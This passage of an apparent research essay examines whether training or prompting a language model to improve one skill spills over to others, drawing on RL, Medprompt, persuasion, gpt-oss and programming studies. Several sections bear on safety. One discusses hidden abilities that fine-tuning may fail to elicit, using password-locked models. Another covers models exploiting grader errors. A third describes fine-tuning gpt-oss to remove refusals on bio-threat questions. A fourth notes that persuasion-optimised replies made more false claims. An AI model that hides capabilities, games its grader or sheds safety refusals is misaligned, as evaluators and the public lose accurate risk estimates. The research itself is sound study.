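| Problem A | 10% | 60% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.05% | 92% | 12% |
| Average | 5.5% | 30% | 96% | 56% |

Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, while Pass@256 falls from 96% to 56%. The improvement on problem A doesn't affect Pass@256 because the base model would almost certainly have solved A at least once in 256 attempts.

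Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version after 128 attempts. The team concludes that RL makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and does not give it new ones.

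With so many attempts, a base model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Luck can't explain much of the result on these problems, although the check covered few of them. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation (SFT on a stronger model's answers) can extend the range of problems a model solves.

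### Whether RL adds new abilities

The main reply is that the RL runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does widen the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues call that result broadly consistent with their own from October 2026, in which the direction of the change depended on the test, the base model and the training data.

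On most tests, especially in mathematics, RL raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024. The clearest exception was BoxNet, a puzzle that the base models rarely solved. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's Pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1024 also rose, but its Pass@1 fell. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the change in its Pass@1024 on CodeContests.

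The BoxNet result looks at first like a new ability, because after RL the model solved puzzles that the base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. If the base model had solved every puzzle 3.8% of the time, it would have solved practically all of them at least once in that many attempts. It never solved two thirds of them, so its successes were concentrated in the remaining third.

But Cheng and colleagues show that RL could produce the same result by changing how often the model uses its existing strategies. A model that solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts has a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024. If RL makes the necessary strategy fifty times more likely, that chance rises to over 99% without the model learning a new strategy. Pass@1024 is most sensitive to problems that the model solves roughly once in a thousand attempts, so it rises if RL makes the rare strategies for those problems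 more common and falls if RL makes them rarer.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question what a fall in Pass@256 means. RL usually takes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success per attempt is about 1/8, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, 1 − (7/8)^256, is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise Pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

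Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly found that after ordinary RL, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but newly solved 5.4%. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when a model becomes able to solve new ones. Some of these gains and losses must be chance, because a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any given 256.

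Other papers from 2026 also disagree about whether RL extends what a base model can do. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL that explores only through the model's own answers cannot go beyond what the base model already contains. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RL promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so counting correct final answers overstates the base model's reasoning ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a small study of a one-billion-parameter model, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that Pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and Pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret this as elicitation, because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake hardly changed.

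Sampling can't fully settle the dispute, because no practical number of attempts can distinguish a probability of zero from one in ten million. The distinction may not matter much for selective improvement. A team can pick the one correct solution out of 1,024 when a program can check the answers, but it can't do that with philosophical arguments. A model that produces a good argument once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a philosopher, and training it to do so half the time would be a large improvement, whether or not the ability counts as new.

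### How few choices separate the two models

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of an RL model's advantage over its base model comes from a small number of tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL, which raised its Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened for about 4% of tokens. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

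The RL model always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with the same word raised its score to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from RL. Since the word has no mathematical content, it probably works by steering the model towards longer, more careful answers, which could also help in other subjects that reward care.

The remaining choices are harder to interpret. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer, easily enough for the RL model to supply the key steps. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at the same points instead, the score reached only 14.7%. The RL model therefore did more than make the base model stick to its first choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether it contributed better habits or better mathematics.

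Borrowing a few tokens also preserved more variety. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model solved 61.4%. Much of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be unnecessary for the gain in accuracy, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve one skill without losing others. But the combination has to run both models at every step, so it is a research tool rather than a practical way to build a selective model.

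### Why fine-tuning can miss an ability

Despite the successes with locked models, a model may have an ability that a few demonstrations don't bring out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several reasons this could happen.

Demonstrations may show a method that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one using its own methods. Good demonstrations are also expensive. One was often enough in the password experiments, but a handful may be too few for some skills. For tasks beyond human ability, nobody can write adequate demonstrations.

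RL doesn't need demonstrations, but it can only reinforce a good answer if the model produces one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, it produced too few correct solutions for RL to work well. RL also depends on the grader. If the people scoring the answers can't tell an excellent argument from a merely persuasive one, training may bring out persuasiveness and leave the better arguments hidden.

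Redwood Research also points out that a test with hidden abilities can only show whether fine-tuning restores performance the researchers have already seen, so it can't reveal an ability that no known prompt or training brings out. This limit matters for philosophy, where nobody knows how good a current model's best arguments could be.

A null result can therefore be ambiguous. If fine-tuning on philosophy fails to raise the philosophy score, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may have been poor. If the philosophy score rises but the code score stays the same, the model might still have improved at code in ways that better elicitation would reveal, since the test used only a plain code prompt.

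A better test would elicit the second skill separately, before and after training. Suppose the base model scores 30 on code with a plain prompt and 50 with a few coding demonstrations. Training then raises its philosophy score by 20 points with either kind of prompt. If its code score stays at 30 with the plain prompt but rises to 58 with the demonstrations, the plain prompt misses the spillover that matters, because s is zero by the first measure and 0.4 by the second.

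Conversely, if the plain code score rises to 45 while the elicited score stays at 50, s is 0.75 on the plain prompt and zero after elicitation. The philosophy training has then only saved the next team a few coding demonstrations. Since such demonstrations are often easy to produce, much of the spillover measured with plain prompts may add little to what a determined team could already get from the base model.

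## Whether a method that works for one capability works for another

A prompt doesn't change the model itself, so a prompt that helps with arithmetic has no effect on philosophy unless someone also adds it to philosophical questions. Any gain in a second subject therefore comes from reusing the method, not from spillover. This makes prompting a good place to start estimating r, the second capability's gain divided by the first's.

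### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains several questions with worked answers. Each kind of task needed its own examples, and performance fell when the examples did not match the questions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". The model wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt then asked for the answer in the form the test required, such as a number or a letter. Only the second prompt changed across the twelve tests.

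The results for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, varied enormously. The last column takes GSM8K as the first capability.

| Test | Plain prompt | Step by step | Gain | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 | – |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 2.0 |
| AddSub (simpler arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) | 0.2 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 1.9 |
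| Tracking shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 21.1 | 0.7 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 | −0.1 |

Format can distort r as much as it distorts s. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the method raised the score from 12.7 to 54.8, which would make r about 1.4. But guessing would score about 50, so the plain prompt must have failed to produce usable answers. When Kojima and colleagues changed the wording that asked for the final answer, the method lowered the score from 54.3 to 52.3, making r slightly negative.

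The model still did better with eight worked examples than with the sentence, scoring 48.7 on GSM8K and 93.0 on MultiArith. The sentence alone produced about four fifths of the gain that the examples did on each test, without anyone having to write examples for the task.

Later evidence shows that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompting raised the average score on those tasks from 45.5 to 56.9, but on all other tasks only from 56.1 to 56.8. The second gain is about 6% of the first, so r is about 0.06. The other tasks started higher but still had about 44 points of room to improve, so a ceiling is unlikely to explain the difference.

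Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. The prompt mainly helped models carry out calculations, and helped less with planning them. Anyone can use the same prompt in a new subject, but most subjects don't involve the kind of work it improves. Philosophical argument is probably one of those subjects, although some of it involves formal logic.

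### From a prompt to reasoning models

By 2024, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reasoned step by step on many problems without a special prompt. That year OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes these models as trained to automate the prompting trick of 2022. If so, a method researchers developed on arithmetic and toy puzzles became part of how companies train general models.

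The resemblance is strong, and a method called STaR, also from 2022, was an intermediate step. A model wrote several lines of reasoning and was then fine-tuned on those that reached a correct answer. RL can use the same idea without a separate round of fine-tuning, by rewarding correct answers directly.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how little of the original method RL needs. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek trained it from a base model without any human examples of reasoning, rewarding correct answers and a format with a marked space for thinking. The format kept the idea of writing out steps, and the reward determined which steps were useful. Prompting had already shown that written steps help, which plausibly encouraged companies to try this. But that influence is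 hard to prove, because a team that had never heard of the prompt could have discovered the same behaviour through RL.

### Medprompt

Medprompt is a more direct test of reuse, because a team at Microsoft built it for one field and then tried it in others. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, wanted to raise the scores of GPT-4 on medical exams without fine-tuning. Medprompt has three components:

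- For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
- Each of these examples includes step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. If the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the program discarded the example.
- GPT-4 answers the exam question five times with the answer options in a different order, and the most common answer wins.

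On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the score rose to 90.2%, from 81.4% with five fixed examples. The team added the techniques one at a time and credited 3.4 points to the written reasoning and 2.2 points each to the examples and the voting. These shares are approximate because they depend on the order of the additions.

The team then used the unchanged method on eight other tests. Six covered electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and two were nursing exams. The average gain over a plain prompt was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the nine medical tests, so the ratio of the two gains, r, is about 1.03. The nursing exams are close to medicine, and the published average doesn't show the gain for each subject, but such similar averages are good evidence that little in the method was specific to medicine.

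The value of r is lower on a broader test. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that Medprompt raised the overall score on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, by 2.7 points, from 86.4% with five examples to 89.1%. Against the same kind of baseline, the nine medical scores rose by an average of 7.1 points, so r is about 0.4. If gains are measured by the share of errors removed (20% for MMLU and 43% for the medical tests), r rises to 0.46.

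Part of the medical gain may have come from a better model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) attributes the medical baselines to the first release of GPT-4 and the Medprompt scores to the later GPT-4 Turbo. If the newer model accounts for some of the 7.1 points, Medprompt's own medical gain was smaller and the true r for MMLU is higher than 0.4.

Reuse was also quick. Microsoft said its team explored a wider set of benchmarks, designed prompts for them and scored the results in a couple of days. To reach 90.1% on MMLU, the team had to add simpler prompts and a rule for combining the answers to Medprompt. The mathematics and code scores in the same announcement came from plain prompts. Medprompt's voting works most naturally when there are few possible answers. Two philosophical essays will almost never be identical, so the original team suggested choosing the essay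 most similar to the others, but did not test this.

Medprompt transferred less well to a newer kind of model. With a plain prompt, o1-preview beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on eight of nine medical tests, and scored 96.0% on MedQA. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, and its developers advise against asking it to think step by step because it already does so. Of Medprompt's techniques, only voting helped on every test. The researchers think that training had begun to build the principles behind such prompts into models. A published prompting method may therefore give other teams a large advantage that mostly disappears after a year or two.

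### Reinforcement learning with answers a program can check

RL takes more work to move between subjects than a prompt, but the algorithm itself is general. In the Guru project, Cheng and colleagues used one algorithm, GRPO, for all six subjects. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

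where Rᵢ is its reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

Nothing in the formula depends on the subject. But if all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The questions therefore have to suit the model as well as the subject, and each subject needs its own grader. The Guru team had to rebuild both:

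| Subject | How the grader works | Questions collected | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compares the final answer, allowing for different notation | 162,300 | 54,400 |
| Code | Runs the program on test cases | 32,100 | 18,100 |
| Science | A small language model compares the answer with a reference | 232,000 | 3,600 |
| Logic | Compares the final answer | 16,200 | 6,300 |
| Simulation | Compares the final answer | 227,000 | 3,700 |
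| Tables | Compares the final answer | 15,300 | 6,100 |

The team removed duplicates, questions that a weaker model almost always solved, and questions that a stronger model never solved. It also removed questions that the weaker model solved more often than the stronger one, because this usually indicated a mistake in the answer key. It used a stricter filter for science, where both the data and the grader were noisier. The team kept less than 2% of the science questions, compared with a third of the mathematics questions. Not every discarded question was bad, because the team also limited some large sets by random sampling.

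The rebuilt data made a large difference in some subjects. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 39.4 on Zebra puzzles, while three models that other teams had trained from the same base, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1.0 or less. On LiveCodeBench it scored 16.5, compared with 5.5 to 8.5 for the others. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, it scored only 3.3 despite training on puzzles of the same kind. The right algorithm, data and grader were not enough there because the model could rarely find a correct answer.

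These scores don't give r, because the comparison is between finished models and not with the untrained base. Li and colleagues' experiments on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough estimate. RL on competition mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 19.6 points, and RL on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles raised the puzzle score by 76.4, so r is about 3.9. The test puzzles resembled the training puzzles much more closely than MATH500 resembled the training problems, so the exact number means little. But the result is strong evidence that r can be well above zero when a team can generate puzzles and check the answers automatically.

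A model trained to use a tool in one subject can also use the same tool in others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The model then used the interpreter in other subjects, for example to calculate gas pressures in a chemistry problem. It averaged 53.2 on three broader tests, compared with 44.7 for an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B without the tool. An untrained version with the tool scored 38.7, so access to Python alone can't explain the gain.

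The team never trained on those other subjects, so this is spillover, with s of about 0.25 if MATH500 is the target. But it weakens the practical distinction between spillover and reuse. Normally a second team has to set up the method again for a new subject, whereas this model's tool use carried over to the other subjects.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

A model can improve after RL without learning anything from the reward. Shao and colleagues (2025), cited by the Guru team, found that random rewards, and even rewards for answers known to be wrong, considerably improved mathematical reasoning. The effect was often large in Qwen models and much smaller in other families. Another team improved reasoning without an answer key by training the model only to be more certain of its output.

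A random reward favours no particular answer on average, so the improvement must come from some other effect of the training, such as more frequent use of habits the model already had. This fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which training without a reward for correct answers produced almost three quarters of the usual gain. Qwen's pretraining probably gave it useful mathematical habits that are easy to bring out.

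An accidental gain in the first subject lowers r and can hide successful reuse in the second. In an invented example, RL with correct rewards raises mathematics by 20 points and code by 5, so r is 0.25. With random rewards, mathematics still rises by 15 points and code doesn't change. Subtracting the random-reward gains leaves 5 points from the correct rewards in each subject, so r is 1. An accidental gain in code would instead make r look too high. An experiment on reuse should include a random-reward run in both subjects, preferably with models from two families.

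### Forecasting

Forecasting seems like a natural next subject because no expert has to judge an answer once the event has happened. Guru contains no forecasting questions, so its results provide no value of r for this step. The mathematics does show which parts of the method would have to change.

Instead of a right or wrong answer, the model gives a probability p that an event will happen. A standard reward is

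R = 1 − (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This rewards honesty, because a model gets the highest average reward by giving the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, forecasting 0.6 earns 0.78, and forecasting 0.9 earns 0.75.

The differences between forecasts are small and the outcomes are noisy, so the outcome of any one question may favour the worse forecast. About 340 independent questions of this kind would be needed for the advantage of a forecast of 0.7 over one of 0.6 to be twice its standard error. In mathematics, by contrast, a single check against the answer key is enough to tell which of two answers is correct.

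Even the algorithm can't carry over unchanged from mathematics to forecasting. Suppose GRPO compares two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, for many events with a true chance of 70%. The forecast of 0.9 gets the higher reward when the event happens, and 0.7 gets it when the event doesn't. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns every difference, whatever its size, into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The forecast of 0.9 therefore has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.02, and training correctly favours 0.7. Removing the division deletes only one term from the formula, but a team that copied the mathematics setup would not have done it.

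The data is harder to replace. Someone has to collect forecasting questions whose outcomes the model couldn't have read about in pretraining, and any search tool must hide pages published after the forecast date. Unlike mathematics problems, forecasting questions go out of date, because a model trained on later text can answer them from memory. Questions about the next ten years also take ten years to resolve.

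Forecasting may still be close to AI research in one respect, because predicting which of two training runs will give the better model is itself a forecasting question, and it can resolve within days. A team that had learned to train good forecasters could use nearly the same method to train models to predict experiment results, with new questions and the same reward. I would therefore not be surprised by a high r between forecasting and AI research, even if training on election questions did not itself make a model better at AI research.

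### Open-ended tasks and written rubrics

Events don't provide a correct answer for grading essays, advice or philosophical arguments either, so DeepSeek added a different kind of reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company followed its first stage of RL with SFT on both reasoning and other tasks, such as writing, then ran a second stage of RL to make the model more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, reports that the SFT data had about 800,000 samples. It adds that the first stage of RL used only fixed rules as rewards, while the second also used neural networks that estimated which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek could keep RL as the general approach, but it needed new data and a new way to grade answers.

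A rubric makes the grader's standards explicit. A rubric for a philosophical objection might give four points for identifying the premise in dispute, three for describing the opposing view fairly and three for avoiding irrelevant claims. Another language model checks each item, and an objection that meets the first two earns a reward of 0.7. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite four projects from 2025 that used rubrics to extend RL to general subjects.

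The training loop and the program that adds up the points can stay the same from one subject to another, but each subject needs its own criteria and its own evidence that the grader applies them well. For example, a rubric for machine-learning research would have to reward things like fair comparisons between experiments, which a philosophy rubric wouldn't help assess.

Mistakes by the grader also do more harm in some subjects than in others. If a grader reverses its verdict at random on three answers in ten, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers shrinks to 0.4 of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.3). More data can make up for this as long as the error rate stays below one half, the point at which the reward is completely random. Consistent mistakes are worse, because more training makes the model better at exploiting them. For example, Claude Opus 4 gave a rating of 0.9 to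 an objection that experts considered nearly worthless. A model trained with that grader might learn to write more objections of the same kind.

The science part of Guru was easier to grade than philosophy because the grader had a reference answer for every question and only had to judge whether the response matched it. A philosophy grader usually has no reference answer, so the main way to check the grader is to compare its judgments with those of experts.

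### What another team could take

A published algorithm is easy to apply to a different capability. GRPO can be written as one formula, and Medprompt needed only new training questions to work on law and engineering. Keeping such methods secret would offer little protection once another team had thought of them, and many are already public.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* points out that fine-tuning for a specialist field often requires experts or professionally labelled data, as when leading clinicians helped to build Google's medical model Med-PaLM. But GPT-4 could replace the clinicians' written explanations. With five fixed examples and no voting, it scored 86.9% on MedQA using its own written reasoning and 83.8% using reasoning written by clinicians. The Medprompt team still needed correct answers to the training questions, which allowed them to discard bad reasoning automatically.

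Philosophy has no answer key, so the method relies on expert ratings to judge answers. A team working on a different capability would have to collect its own ratings, unless a program could already check answers in that subject.

Techniques for collecting and using ratings are easier to apply to another capability than the ratings themselves. A project on philosophy might discover how to choose raters, how to combine their ratings when they disagree, or how to stop a model from exploiting its grader. These techniques would add little to ordinary coding, where tests already provide a reward, but they could help much more with parts of AI research that also lack a quick check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. A team could publish its philosophical ratings, which are harder to reuse, without explaining the techniques.

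## Deliberate attempts to raise one capability in large models

The controlled experiments on spillover mostly used small open models and subjects with an answer key. AI companies and government researchers have also tried to raise single skills in much larger models, usually to win a contest or to find out how dangerous a model could become. One attempt was medical prompting, and others targeted persuasion, biology, cyber attacks and competitive programming. Few of these teams measured spillover, because they weren't studying it, but their results show how much one skill improves when a well-funded team tries to raise it.

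### Persuasion

Persuasion resembles philosophical argument in that no program can check how good a reply is. But researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured it this way with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

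The team tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The team tested both methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The table compares these methods with two other changes that made models more persuasive. The last column shows the change in the share of factual claims that the team's automated fact-checker rated accurate.

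| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 in GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, about a third, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller Llama model went from roughly 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Among open models with identical chat training, ten times as much computing power in pretraining added 1.83 points. At that rate, matching the reward model's gain would take nearly 20 times the computing power.

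Hackenburg and colleagues class both methods as post-training, but the reward model doesn't change the persuading model's parameters. It only picks among replies that model could already write. So s is zero for every other capability, because removing the reward model leaves the original Llama model. For the same reason, forgetting can't explain the fall in accuracy. The chosen replies contained more factual claims (1.15 more per conversation), and a slightly larger share of those claims were wrong.

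The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the team told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Still, anyone who uses the more persuasive system also gets more errors. Raising one capability can therefore have an important side effect even when it doesn't spill over to other capabilities.

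Choosing the best reply only helps if the candidates differ. Suppose their persuasiveness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of ρ with it. The top-rated of 12 candidates is then better than a random one by an average of about

1.63 × ρ × σ

With 20 candidates, the multiplier is 1.87. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, even though one of the two rounds used 20 candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent answers, which would make σ smaller. The same problem could arise in philosophy. If a model makes much the same argument every time, choosing among its attempts will gain little, even with a perfect judge.

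OpenAI's post-training had a larger effect on persuasion than either targeted method. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.50 points. Outsiders don't know what the newer version's training was for. If it was meant to make the model more helpful in general, most of the gain in persuasion was a side effect.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models no longer need special training to persuade better than experts. The researchers gave frontier models only a prompt to argue with facts, and the models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Models limited to human speed and about 50 words per message did no better than coached debaters. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of relevant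 information quickly, an ability that companies improve for many other reasons.

The 2026 team published the statistics from its conversations but withheld nearly all the transcripts. It did so partly because they contained personal data and partly because others could use transcripts marked with changes of opinion to train more persuasive models.

### Biology and cyber skills in OpenAI's open models

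In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had millions of dollars of computing power, and fine-tuned one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyber attacks.

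Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The largest apparent gain was on long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model scored about 0%, human experts about 20%, and the fine-tuned copy more than the experts. The released model scored so low because it refused to answer, so much of this gain came from the fine-tuned copy being willing to answer. The paper's other biology tests are better evidence about capability because refusals were rare on them.

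Results on those tests were more modest. The fine-tuned copy was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a skill the team had specifically targeted. It scored one point higher than o3, a more capable OpenAI model of the time, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

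Cyber skill barely improved. The main test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Other ways of eliciting cyber skill added no more than four percentage points. The researchers also tested models on emulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, and every model scored 0% without hints. More attempts would help on the capture-the-flag challenges, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them at least once.

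Wallace and colleagues explain the difference between the two fields by noting that most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so refusals weren't lowering its score there, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly, making mistakes with its tools, or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

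This is close to a test of method reuse, because the same team applied similar training to two capabilities of one model. At face value, r is low, since biology improved and cyber skill hardly did. But if the part of the biology gain that came from removing refusals doesn't count as capability, the denominator shrinks and r becomes hard to interpret. r may also be low because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with RL on a broad range of tasks, including agentic ones, leaving little to gain from more training of the same kind.

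The main results cover each copy only in its own field, so they don't give a value of s. Some positive spillover is likely, because better browsing would probably help with many subjects besides biology. Habits such as good time management would help with even more subjects if a team managed to train them.

OpenAI tracks a third dangerous capability, self-improvement, which includes the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not try to raise it, because they considered the model far from a dangerous level and thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise such agentic skills much. Critics of selective improvement worry about this skill in particular. Wallace and colleagues had access to some of the best training methods in the industry, but they did not test their judgement.

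According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned copies did not reach its "High" level in biology or cyber attacks. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have fallen short of the model's full potential because their training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills. However, their failure to raise cyber skill was not due to a lack of computing power or expertise.

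### A specialised programming system and a general one

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a system built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), with a later general model. The contest has six hard programming problems. OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems.

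OpenAI's engineers then added a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with inputs to test them on. The procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs, scored each group, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem from the best groups. Ratings from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show what each step contributed:

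| System | Rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, after more RL on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| The same, without programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 122 |
| Early version of o3 | 2724 | 510 |

Specialisation added 541 rating points, enough to finish ahead of o1 in about 96% of contests under the usual rating formula. A quarter of those points came from training. The rest came from choosing among the programs the model wrote, which does not affect its other skills.

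At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 50 random submissions per problem, it would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure could not reliably select them.

OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, which scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. This time OpenAI used a much simpler selection method, generating about a thousand programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing power. During RL, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with that of its faster solution.

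OpenAI also used far more computing power to train o3 than o1, so o3's higher score does not establish that general training beats specialisation. OpenAI gives no breakdown of that training by subject, and the same resources spent entirely on programming might have produced an even higher score. The comparison is stronger evidence that a specialised lead can be short-lived. The contest took place in 2024, and by February 2025 OpenAI had published the result of a general model that scored almost twice as many points.

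OpenAI reports no scores for o1-ioi outside programming contests, so the spillover from its extra RL on programming is unknown. That training might have helped or harmed its mathematics, for example. o3 did much better than o1 at fixing faults in real software, but o3's training was broad, so its broad gains are no evidence about what narrow training would do.

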